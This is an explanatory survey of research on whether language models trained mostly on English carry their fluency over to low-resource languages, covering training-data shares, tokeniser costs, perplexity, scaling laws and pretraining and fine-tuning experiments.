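# How far language models trained mostly on English carry their fluency over to low-resource languages

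## What it means for fluency to carry over from English

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers split a huge collection of documents into tokens (whole words, pieces of words or sometimes single bytes) and adjust the model until it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. Most of what the model learns about a language's spelling, grammar and idiom comes from this stage, called pretraining. Fine-tuning comes next, a much smaller round of training, often on example requests and answers, that makes the model follow instructions.

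English makes up most of the pretraining text of many of the models whose makers publish figures. People still use these models to write in languages such as Amharic, Irish or Zulu, and the results are often readable. How good the writing is and how much of its quality comes from English are separate questions. The second is harder to answer, because a model whose training text is 95% English may still have been trained on a great deal of Irish.

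### How uneven the training text is

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of how multilingual training scales, reports that only 8% of the tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models were not English. *UberWeb* (2026) applies that share to the nine trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.2 and estimates roughly 100 billion tokens for each of the seven non-English languages that Meta supports. There is no estimate for languages outside this group.

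Some newer models lean even further towards English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) puts the multilingual share of the training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano at 5%, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the nineteen languages in that share. None is native to sub-Saharan Africa. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists only eleven languages for a much larger model, which Nvidia trained on 20 trillion tokens.

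Few developers publish training token counts for every language. *MrBERT* (2026) reports them for a model that processes text rather than generating it, but its table still gives a fair idea of a training mix built for European languages. English accounts for 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens, Irish for 638 million and Occitan for 191 million, so there are about 6,500 English tokens for each Irish one.

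Apertus, a Swiss model, is at the other extreme. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the tokens non-English. Most of these languages still make up very little of the data. The non-English web text comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection in which the forty largest languages account for 97.6% of the documents. The developers reduced this imbalance somewhat by keeping only a tenth or a third of the documents in twenty large languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages together make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb-2. The Apertus team had fine-tuning data in only 149 languages.

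English was the content language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Websites vary widely in size, so this is a rough measure of how much online text is in English, but a training mix that is 92% English seems to reflect developers' choices as well as the makeup of the web.

A language's share of the training data can also differ a good deal depending on whether it is measured in documents, bytes or tokens. *TokEval* (2026) describes a 25-gigabyte mix, made to resemble real ones, with 266 times as much Russian as Tamil. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on a mix with the same composition. When the tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, had learned from English alone, Tamil's share of the bytes the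 model trained on was 41% below its share of the bytes drawn for training.

No public table shows how much of each language the leading closed models were trained on. The makers of many downloadable models often reveal little about the data beyond the token count, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues complain, and sometimes not even that. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen* (2026) relies on six guessed mixtures because the developers of Qwen3.8, a recent Chinese model, disclosed neither the mix nor the total. Calling a closed model "mostly English" is therefore usually an inference. Saying that it never saw a particular language is a weaker inference, because collections labelled English contain stray text in other languages, and the software that sorts documents by language makes mistakes.

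### What "low-resource" measures

A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing Dutch, which has around 29 million native speakers and had two million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which has 18 million native speakers but had only 5,500 articles.

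"The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World" sorts 2,485 languages into six classes by how much raw text and how much annotated text each one has. It estimates raw text from the number of Wikipedia pages, and text that people have annotated for some task from the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

| Class | Name | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
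| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Afrikaans, Indonesian |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Spanish |

A common definition of low-resource languages covers those in classes 0 to 2. *SIB-200* (2023), a topic-classification test in 205 languages, uses this definition and counts 128 of its languages as low-resource.

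The classes are useful but dated, and some placements are odd. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reproduces the scheme with Slovene as an example of class 0, the class with "exceptionally limited resources". But Slovene has 10.4 billion tokens in the MrBERT mix, sixteen times as many as Irish, which is two classes higher. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for revising the classes based on how much text each language has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That is surely the better measure for a question about pretraining.

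Research papers use "low-resource" even more loosely. *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* (McGiff and Nikolov, 2025) reviewed 54 studies and found that the "low-resource" languages they modelled most often were Bengali and Hindi. Some papers counted Turkish as low-resource and others as high-resource. A good result "for low-resource languages" may therefore come from a language with millions of web documents, so it helps to check which language was studied before applying the result to Wolof.

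### Four ways for a text to fail

Suppose someone asks a model for a sentence about a fisherman, and the model answers:

*The fisherman mended his net before the tide came in.*

When a user asks for an answer in Swahili, Swahili is the target language, the one the model is supposed to write in. If the model answers in English, it has produced off-target text, which is output wholly or partly in another language. The same answer would be fine if the user had asked for English.

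*Fisherman he mend the net of him before the tide has came in.*

Fluency means how grammatical and natural a text reads to a native speaker, whatever its content. A text can be grammatical without being natural. "The fisherman carried out the mending of his net before the coming in of the tide" breaks no rule of grammar, but hardly any English speaker would write it. Linguists call such wording translationese when it shows that a text was first written in another language. It is an obvious worry with a model trained mostly on English, which might write grammatically correct Irish sentences that follow English phrasing. A test that checks only for grammatical errors will miss this problem.

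*The fisherman lived alone, and every evening his wife met him at the door of the house they shared.*

Each clause is fluent, but the clauses contradict each other, so the sentence fails on coherence, which is how well the parts of a text fit together. Such a contradiction is easy to spot in one sentence, but finding one in a three-page story takes patient reading.

*The fisherman waited for the tide, which the pull of Mars raises twice a day.*

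Here only the fact is wrong.

Published results often mix these up. A model that answers school-exam questions correctly in Zulu has shown that it can read Zulu and knows some facts, but not that it can write a decent paragraph of Zulu. The opposite error is also possible. A rater who scores fluency without checking the language would give the first sentence full marks as Swahili, whether that rater is a person or an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human rater).

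### Transfer and exposure

When a model trained mostly on English writes good Irish, one explanation is cross-lingual transfer, meaning that training on English improved its Irish. This is possible because much of what makes a text good is not specific to one language (a pronoun needs something to refer to, a story needs an ending), and a model might learn it once and use it in every language. The other explanation is exposure, meaning that the model writes Irish well because it saw a lot of Irish in training, and the English training did not help.

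Even a tiny percentage of a model's training data can be a lot of text. One hundredth of one percent of 15 trillion tokens is 1.5 billion tokens. Irish makes up about the same share of the MrBERT mix, which has a smaller total. If Irish takes roughly two tokens per word (a guess), the mix contains some 300 million words of Irish, equivalent to nearly four thousand novels and more than most Irish speakers will ever read in the language.

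*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026), which describes an open collection of text in South African languages, reports 2.48 billion training tokens of Afrikaans, 6.7 million of Sepedi and 0.8 million of isiNdebele, which is about a handful of novels. If a model trained on so little isiNdebele wrote it fluently, exposure alone would be a poor explanation. Transfer would be a serious candidate, though it might come from Zulu, a close relative of isiNdebele, rather than from English.

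Studying finished models will rarely settle which explanation is right, because languages with plenty of text also tend to share an alphabet with English, and often ancestry as well. Both explanations therefore predict that models will be more fluent in German than in Amharic. An experiment can separate them by holding the target-language text fixed and varying the English, or the other way round. Longpre and colleagues make this distinction in their equations, which have separate terms for text in the target language and text in other languages.

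### Perplexity, and why tokenisers spoil it

Experiments of that kind need a number for how well a model has learned a language, and the usual one is perplexity. Take a text of $N$ tokens, $t_1$ to $t_N$, that a person wrote. At each position the model gives the true next token some probability $p$, and

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right).$$

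A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means that the model is better at predicting other people's writing, which is related to, but not the same as, writing well.

The trouble is the $N$. Suppose that two models read the same 60-byte sentence, and that both give the sentence as a whole a probability of $2^{-60}$. They predict it equally well. Model A's tokeniser cuts the sentence into 12 tokens and model B's into 30. Then

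- A has a perplexity of $2^{60/12}=2^5=32$;
- B has a perplexity of $2^{60/30}=2^2=4$.

B is no better, even though its score looks eight times better. It spreads the same uncertainty over more steps, which are easier because the second half of a word is easy to guess from the first. The effect is largest, and does the most harm, in languages whose words some tokenisers split into many more pieces than others do.

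The standard repair divides by something that no tokeniser can change. For a text of $B$ bytes,

$$\text{bits per byte}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})=\frac{N}{B}\log_2\mathrm{PPL}.$$

Both models now score exactly 1 bit per byte. This measure is fair for comparing two models on the same text, but not for comparing two languages. UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for an Amharic character, so a model's uncertainty about Amharic text is divided among more bytes. It is safer to compare languages by the total bits for translations of the same passage. Longpre and colleagues instead use a version of the training loss that does not depend on the vocabulary.

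### What a finely chopped language costs

Tokeniser fertility is the average number of tokens per word in a text. Fertility is high when the tokeniser was trained on little text in a language, because few of that language's words or word-parts then have their own token.

Splitting words into more tokens affects the user in three ways. Providers charge by the token, so the same text costs more. Models write one token at a time, so a word split into five tokens takes about five times as long to write as a word kept as one. The context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, holds a fixed number of tokens, so there is less room for a long story and the instructions for it.

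Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured all this on professionally translated sentences with eleven tokenisers. Every African language needed more tokens than English on every tokeniser. The smallest ratio was 1.29, for Swahili on the tokeniser of BLOOM, an older multilingual model. The table gives some of the figures for GPT-5's tokeniser. The cost is for one year of a chat service that handles a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output.

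| Language | Tokens per word | Words that fit in 128,000 tokens | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 105,000 | $183,000 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 78,000 | $247,000 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 68,000 | $281,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 57,000 | $339,000 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 47,000 | $412,000 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 14,000 | $1,345,000 |
| N'Ko | 10.86 | 12,000 | $1,630,000 |

Some West Africans write Bambara and its close relatives in a script called N'Ko. Bambara in Latin letters needs only 2.41 tokens a word, so most of the token penalty comes from the script. A different tokeniser can also reduce this kind of penalty. The tokeniser of Google's Gemma 4 needs 3.04 tokens for an Amharic word, a third of GPT-5's figure.

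The dollar amounts may be misleading because Somide's cost model multiplies 1,000 words by each language's fertility, which assumes that a translation has as many words as the original. Zulu expresses in one word what takes several in English. If 700 Zulu words were enough to translate 1,000 English ones (an invented figure), the true cost ratio would be about 1.6, not the 2.26 that Somide reports. Sesotho, a relative of Zulu, is written with many of its prefixes as separate words, which is probably part of why it seems so cheap at 1.70. Somide acknowledges that word counts inflate fertility for languages like Zulu and also reports characters and bytes per token, which give the same ranking of scripts.

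Somide found practically no correlation (r = 0.04) between fertility and the accuracy of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, on three benchmarks in fifteen languages. Amharic averaged 59% at nearly nine tokens a word, while Wolof averaged 37% at under two. Somide argues that accuracy follows the amount of training text, which is plausible, but the study did not measure that amount. The benchmarks test knowledge, inference and arithmetic, and only one of the fifteen languages uses a script other than Latin, so how fertility affects the quality of writing remains an open question.

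## Experiments that vary the pretraining text

Nobody can distinguish transfer from exposure to the target language without knowing what text a model was trained on. Some early papers on cross-lingual transfer assumed that their models had been trained only on English. They tested these models on other languages, found that the models did surprisingly well, and attributed the success to transfer.

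### Foreign text in "English" corpora

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over every line of five English training collections and the first 14% of a sixth, C4. They found about 320,000 tokens of non-English text in a collection of books, 201 million in a news crawl and an estimated 406 million in C4, whose makers had already filtered it for English. Other languages made up only 0.78% of the training text for RoBERTa and 0.22% for T5, two widely used English models of the time.

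To check the classifier, the authors read 200 flagged lines from each collection. In a collection of stories, 55 of the 200 were in English, often scraps of dialogue, compared with only three in C4. Most of the flagged lines were entirely in another language, and a few appeared beside their English translation.

They then tested how well the models could guess hidden words and label each word's part of speech in dozens of languages. RoBERTa did better in languages it had seen more of, with a rank correlation of about 0.68 for guessing words and between 0.51 and 0.67 for labelling them. Similarity to English mattered less, with correlations of around 0.3. The link with exposure was weaker for BERT, an older English model, and for T5, probably because their tokenisers replaced many non-Latin characters with an "unknown" placeholder.

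This result is a correlation across languages, not an experiment, because Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain a model on purely English text. They doubted that anyone could assemble enough of it. Their results for individual languages are more informative than the averages. The baseline in the table gives each word its most frequent label.

| Language | Tokens in RoBERTa's training text | Labelling accuracy, large RoBERTa | Baseline |
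|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.8 million | 93.1% | 82.0% |
| Finnish | 1.9 million | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Irish | 89,000 | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Welsh | 28,000 | 70.3% | 73.6% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 10,000 | 76.3% | 80.1% |
| Basque | 7,000 | 72.3% | 77.6% |

In these tests, which did not involve writing, RoBERTa beat the baseline by eight points in Finnish, a language unrelated to English, after training on two million tokens of Finnish. In the four languages with fewer than 100,000 tokens, it did worse than a lookup table. What it had learned from 28 billion tokens of English was not enough to tell Irish nouns from verbs. T5, whose corpus held perhaps three million tokens of Irish, just cleared the Irish baseline with 82.4%.

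Training corpora are now hundreds of times larger, so even a small percentage can be a lot of text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, about half of all the English that RoBERTa was trained on. But a language with only 150 million tokens of digital text could supply at most 0.001% of that corpus, even if the crawler found every page, unless the developers repeated it. Igbo is close to this case, since Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) had 146 million tokens of it to train on in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*. Stray text could therefore explain why an "English" model is good at German, but it is a much weaker explanation for good Igbo.

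### What a token of English is worth

An exchange rate between languages would settle a good part of the question. If a model reads a billion tokens of English, how many tokens of Swahili is that worth to its Swahili? Longpre and colleagues built such a rate into their scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a model will do from its size and its training text. They fitted it to runs from a set of 774 training experiments, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The core of the law is

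$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the target language, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. $N$ is the number of parameters, and $E$ is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. The effective amount of text, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is where the languages come in:

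$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_i \tau_i\,S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}}).$$

Text in the target language, $D_t$, counts in full. Text in each of three other languages counts at its own rate $\tau_i$, and everything else shares a single rate. The function $S$ discounts repetition. As long as the model reads each text once, $S(D)=D$. If there are only $U$ tokens of unique text and the model reads more than that,

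$$S(D)=U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right],$$

which never exceeds $U(1+1/\lambda)$, however often the model rereads the text.

That ceiling is why English could be important for small languages. The web collection used in the study has 770 million tokens of Swahili, 0.03% of the amount it has in English. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 (an invented value), endless rereading would be worth at most 2.3 billion tokens of Swahili. If each English token were worth 0.002 Swahili tokens (also an invented value), a trillion English tokens would add another 2 billion, almost half of the total.

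Including terms for other languages improves the equation's predictions. An equation with only target-language text explained 70% of the variation in held-out multilingual results, while the full equation explained 98%. For language mixes not used in the fit, the figure rose from 64% to 82%. However, these are averages over eight languages, of which only Swahili is low-resource.

To estimate transfer between particular languages, Longpre and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of one language and noted its loss. They then trained a second model on an even mix of that language and a partner, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The score is

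$$\text{score}=2-\frac{\text{tokens the bilingual model needed}}{42\text{ billion}}.$$

If the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, it has trained on exactly 42 billion in the target language, so the partner language neither helped nor hurt and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is +0.5. A model that needs 105 billion scores −0.5, which means the partner language hurt.

The resulting matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 ordered pairs, but the team directly measured only 80 to 90 of these, all drawn from ten languages: English, Russian, Spanish, French, German, Portuguese, Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese and Hindi. To fill in the rest, the team further trained a multilingual model on one language at a time and recorded how its loss on the others changed. A statistical model then converted those changes into scores. It performed well on held-out measured pairs ($R^2=0.85$),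 but those pairs came from the same ten languages, so every score for a language outside that group, such as Urdu or Pashto, is an extrapolation.

English looks like a good partner language. In a matrix of 30 languages, it was among the five most helpful for 19 of them, compared with 16 for French and 13 for Spanish. Related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Swedish and Norwegian, clearly helped each other. English interfered with Chinese, but less so in larger models. Sharing a script seemed to matter even more than sharing a family. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that shared a script and −0.39 for pairs that did not.

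Both averages are below zero, so English may have placed in the top five only because it hurt less than the alternatives. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every partner, but they may still gain something from other languages, because the score mixes two effects. The model may learn something useful from the partner's text, but that text also takes up room in a model of fixed size.

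### Room in the model, or too many languages?

Another set of runs separates the two effects. Longpre and colleagues trained models on between 4 and 50 languages in equal shares and fitted

$$L = E + K^{\phi}\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + K^{\psi}\,\frac{B}{D_t^{\beta}}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of languages. The other symbols keep their meanings, but the team fitted their values afresh. The fit gave $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$, so doubling the number of languages raises the part of the loss that comes from limited model size by about 8% and lowers the part that comes from limited text by about 3%. A developer who wants to go from ten languages to forty without making any of them worse needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, a saving that comes from transfer. However, this transfer comes from all the other languages together,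 in equal shares, whereas most of a mostly-English model's text is in one language.

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) varied the share of English in the training text. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages in two setups. In the first, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other languages. The average loss on those languages hardly changed until English reached about 40%, and then it rose. In the second, the non-English text stayed at 90 billion tokens, and the loss on the other languages barely changed as the researchers added English until it made up 60% of the total.

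The paper presents this as good news because English did no harm, but it is just as interesting that English helped so little. The largest of these runs included 135 billion tokens of English, and if English taught a model much about other languages, the loss on them should have fallen. I would read this differently if those languages had been short of text, but they averaged three billion tokens each.

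 The average could also hide gains in the smallest of them.

A second experiment comes closer to real scarcity. The team trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on a group of Slavic languages (plus Mongolian, which is not Slavic) and a group of languages in Cyrillic script, with English, Russian or both as the dominant language. English and Russian worked equally well when the dominant language made up no more than 50% of the training text. From 60% upwards, when little text was left for the smaller languages, Russian gave a lower loss. Using both worked best at every share. A large related language may therefore help more than English when a language is very short of text. The order of the training text made no lasting difference. Models trained only on English for the first quarter of training ended up with about the same loss on other languages as models trained on all the languages from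 the start.

Researchers have long reported a "curse of multilinguality", in which a model gets worse at each language as more are added. Foroutan and colleagues tested this by training three-billion-parameter models on text that was 40% English and covered between 25 and 400 languages. The loss stayed flat as they added languages in their natural proportions in the web text. It rose by up to 0.1 when they used temperature sampling, a common way to give small languages more weight. At their setting, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets about an eighth as much training.

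They blame limited model capacity and poor data rather than the number of languages. A model of a given size can absorb only so much text in any language, which they call a curse of capacity. Web text in small languages is also often noisy, so boosting it adds more bad text to the training data, which they call a curse of data quality. The capacity explanation agrees with the equation from Longpre and colleagues, in which a larger model makes up for added languages. The data quality explanation is plausible but less certain. Boosting small languages also takes text away from large ones, and when the researchers held the older languages' text constant, the damage shrank but did not vanish. Either noise or competition for capacity could explain the remaining damage. The flat result under natural shares is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the last few hundred languages add almost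 no text.

Longpre and colleagues measured only loss, while Foroutan and colleagues also reported benchmark scores. Neither team had speakers read anything the models wrote, so the fluency of that writing is unknown.

### A small language in a sea of English

Sedova and colleagues came closer to the situation of a low-resource language in a mostly-English model, with a training mix of 97.5% English and 2.5% target language. They chose this ratio by comparing perplexity across mixes from 50:50 to 99:1 in trial runs with English and German. They then used it for every other language, though it is not known whether it is also the best ratio for Igbo.

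For German, French, Chinese and Hindi they imitated scarcity by keeping only about 350 million tokens of each. The comparison runs give the most direct estimate of what English contributes:

| Training text | Perplexity on German | Perplexity on French |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce target text alone, best model size | 29.4 | 19.9 |
| Scarce target text and English, 1.3 billion parameters | 16.6 | 8.9 |
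| Plentiful target text, 1.3 billion parameters | 7.3 | 5.2 |

Adding English text closed about 40% of the gap in loss between training on scarce and plentiful German text, and about 60% of the same gap for French. Additional German text still helped far more than English did. The benefit of English also depended on model size. Adding it worsened the German perplexity of the smallest model, which had 137 million parameters, from 35.7 to 62.9.

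Some of the gain may not come from transfer. A model with only 345 million tokens of German trains on them repeatedly, and its predictions of new text get worse as it memorises them. Mixing in English slows this memorisation, but almost any other text might do the same. German and French are also among the languages closest to English.

Sedova and colleagues tried to increase transfer by replacing words in the English training text with their dictionary translations, either throughout most of the text or only in the part about science. Their example from a recipe begins "Kombinieren der Lamm mit der Zwiebel mixture". They hoped that seeing *Zwiebel* in places where *onion* would normally appear would lead the model to connect the two words.

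They also tried this on four languages that really are short of text. The table shows the 1.3-billion-parameter models' average scores on multiple-choice tests, and the share of words that could be swapped using the dictionaries (the target was 70%).

| Language | Target text alone | With English | Words swapped throughout | Words swapped in science text | Share of words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
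| Swahili | 47.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 29.6% |
| Yoruba | 38.2 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 38.7 | 8.2% |
| Amharic | 44.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 | 40.9 | 13.3% |
| Igbo | 60.1 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 6.1% |

Amharic did best with no English, which the authors think may reflect its script and its distance from English. The other differences are too small to support firm conclusions. One of the tests, on everyday physical reasoning, has only 100 questions per language, and the Igbo score on it jumped by up to 16 points from one saved version of a model to the next. English seems to have lowered scores on school science questions in all three languages that had the test, from 31.2% to 23.0% in Amharic, from 29.4% to 24.9% in Yoruba and from 32.2% to 28.1% in Swahili. Guessing gives about 25%. English greatly improved German perplexity, but no similar benefit is visible in these scores.

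The study is even weaker as evidence about fluency. *Lamm* is neuter in German, so "der Lamm" is a mistake, and the swapped text must contain millions like it. The study did not filter for grammar because its aim was to make words from both languages occur together, not to produce good sentences. Swapping words throughout the text raised French perplexity from 8.9 to 9.4 even as the French test scores improved. A model that had learned "der Lamm" would not lose points for it on a multiple-choice test, and no one rated the models' German.

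### Models that never shared any training

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to assume that a model learned its Swahili through English just because its internal representations of English and Swahili sentences are similar. The paper compares models that had each learned a single language, separately, from different text. Most came from the Goldfish family of small models, the largest of which have 125 million parameters and were each trained on about a gigabyte of text.

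The researchers gave translations of the same sentences to two models and measured whether sentences that were close together in one model were also close in the other. The measure runs from 0 to 1. Across 36 language pairs, the average was 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentence pairs. Scores for low-resource languages were similar. In the middle layer, English and Swahili scored 0.82, compared with 0.24 for shuffled pairs, and English and Amharic scored 0.81, compared with 0.41.

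A simple rotation, fitted on about 4,000 translated sentences, aligned one model's representations with another's closely enough for the researchers to pick out the right translation 89% of the time. They then took the English model's representation of one country's name, rotated it, and put it into the German model in place of another country's, partway through a sentence about capitals. In 85% of cases this made the first country's capital more likely as the German model's answer, against about 50% for random input. The score counts any rise in probability, so the German model need not have given that answer. For the low-resource languages, the researchers ran only the first comparison, without the rotation or the substitution.

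Swahili and English models trained separately thus arrange sentences in much the same way. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from the structure of language and the world that all languages describe. Similar representations inside a multilingual model therefore do not show that it learned the other language from English. They do make transfer easier to understand. If the two arrangements differ by little more than a rotation, a model that knows English may need relatively little Swahili text to connect them, though this is a conjecture. The similarity also depended on the amount of training text, however, growing as the text increased from 5 megabytes to a gigabyte.

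Blevins and Zettlemoyer's audit suggests that stray English could have spoiled the comparison, so Zhou and colleagues ran a language classifier over the training text. It found at most 0.1% English in the non-English collections of the main analysis. That is still up to a megabyte, or about 170,000 words, which is about twice as much as the Irish in RoBERTa's training text and a far larger share of the total. Zhou and colleagues consider it too little to explain their results, which seems right given how strong the similarity is, but they acknowledge that the low-resource collections are noisier. The experiments tested representations and single-word answers, not whether the models write well.

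### Adding text to a model that already exists

Few people who want a good model for a small language can afford to train one from scratch, and doing so would probably be unwise. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on one language with a multilingual model that they trained further on the same language. The multilingual model stayed ahead until the model trained from scratch had processed between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Swahili has 770 million tokens of available text, so reaching even the lower figure would take 187 passes through it. The multilingual model's lead is not purely transfer from other languages, because its earlier training had already included the languages tested. Swahili made up 0.7% of its trillion training tokens, or about nine passes through the available text.

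Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, took this route for Chichewa, a Bantu language of Malawi, and Māori. The name stands for "Bring Your Own Language", and the work comes from Microsoft. They continued the pretraining of a multilingual model on a mix with three ingredients:

- web text in the target language, which a large language model had rewritten to make it clearer and to expand it;
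- educational English web text, machine-translated into the target language;
- educational English web text left in English, so that the model would not forget its English.

The translated text is an unusual form of transfer because its content comes from English, but training on it also counts as exposure to Chichewa. It may teach the model translationese. The rewriting carries a similar risk because the language model that rewrites the genuine Chichewa may itself write Chichewa poorly.

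After this stage the team fine-tuned each model on instructions and blended it with the original. With $G$ for the original pretrained model, $G_{\text{IT}}$ for its instruction-following version and $E$ for the new language expert, the blend is

$$M = G+\alpha\,(G_{\text{IT}}-G)+\beta\,(E-G).$$

The formula starts from the original model's parameters and adds some of the changes made by instruction training and by training on the new language, in proportions set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This lets the blended model keep the original's abilities in English and other languages.

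The finished models scored about 12% higher on average than strong multilingual models across 12 benchmarks. The four-billion-parameter versions beat Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in both languages. Evidently, more target-language text could still add a lot to the transfer already present in a large multilingual model. But the 12% gain reflects the whole procedure, including fine-tuning and blending, so one cannot tell from it how much each ingredient of the text contributed. Benchmark scores also cannot establish that a Māori speaker would find the writing natural. Zamir and colleagues do say that the extra pretraining helps stop the model from slipping into another language mid-sentence, a failure that benchmark scores can easily miss.

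They do not attempt any of this for languages with fewer than about five million words of web text. Models trained on so little, they write, "produce unintelligible outputs". For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, they instead built a translation system that turns the user's request into English and the English answer back into Inuktitut. Accuracy was about 14% higher than when the language model worked directly in Inuktitut. The language model writes only English, so the quality of the Inuktitut depends on the translation system.

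## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning text

A model usually learns most of what it will ever know about a language before fine-tuning begins. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 conversations, after Meta had pretrained it on two trillion tokens. So little fine-tuning text can change how a model uses the Finnish it already knows, but can hardly teach it the language. An influential hypothesis from 2023 holds more generally that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use. How well this holds depends on the amount of fine-tuning text, and some recent projects use a hundred million tokens.

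### Answering in the right language

Early on, English-centred models often answered in English when people wrote in another language. Kew and colleagues studied how many languages the fine-tuning text needed to contain to prevent this. They started with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in another language, adding Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese and French one by one. They tested Falcon, Llama 3 and two sizes of Llama 2, and ran the smaller Llama 2 through five tasks.

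| Task | What the model had to produce | Effect of adding languages |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A free answer | Large gain with the second language, none after the third |
| Sentence simplification | A rewritten sentence | Much the same, if the instructions were in the target language |
| Finding an answer in a passage | A few words | Slight gain |
| Commonsense questions | A letter from A to E | No consistent gain |
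| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | One of three labels | None |

Including the target language in the fine-tuning text made no real difference. The dialogue result partly reflects the scoring. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded each answer's helpfulness on a six-point scale, but the researchers gave the lowest grade to any answer in the wrong language, so a model would have gained a lot just by no longer answering in English.

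The gains also did not extend to languages that were scarce in pretraining. Greek, Hindi and Icelandic do not appear in Meta's published breakdown of Llama 2's training text, so the model had probably seen them only as stray text in the crawl. After multilingual fine-tuning, a language classifier identified its answers as being in the right language, but Kew and colleagues found them "mostly nonsensical". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better in these languages than the small model but was still poor. In languages with more pretraining text, the large model often did as well as it did in English.

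Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, ran a similar experiment on PaLM 2, a Google model with a much more multilingual training mix. They translated 4,640 English requests and answers into eleven languages with Google Translate and fine-tuned twelve models, each on one language. They tested every model in all twelve languages on 617 requests. A larger version of PaLM 2 compared each answer with one from the model fine-tuned on the test language, so a score of 50 meant the two models were equally good.

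Every model could follow instructions in languages missing from its fine-tuning text. The model tuned on Hindi had the lowest average but still scored above 30 in nine of the other eleven languages. Tuning on English, Italian or Spanish transferred best. The researchers checked 240 answers by hand and found that 239 were in the language of the request, a result they attribute to PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining.

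Replacing just 40 of the English examples with examples in the other eleven languages, fewer than four per language, clearly raised the scores in those languages. The researchers then repeated the test with examples in only five languages besides English. Scores also rose in the six languages left out, including Estonian, so the examples must have helped in some way other than by teaching the model those languages.

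Replying in the language of the request is easy to teach because the rule is the same in every language. A model that learns it from Spanish examples can apply it in Finnish, and once the model has written a few Finnish words, it is more likely to continue in Finnish. But fluency depends on thousands of separate facts about each language, such as which case a particular verb takes, and no number of Spanish examples will teach a model those facts about Finnish.

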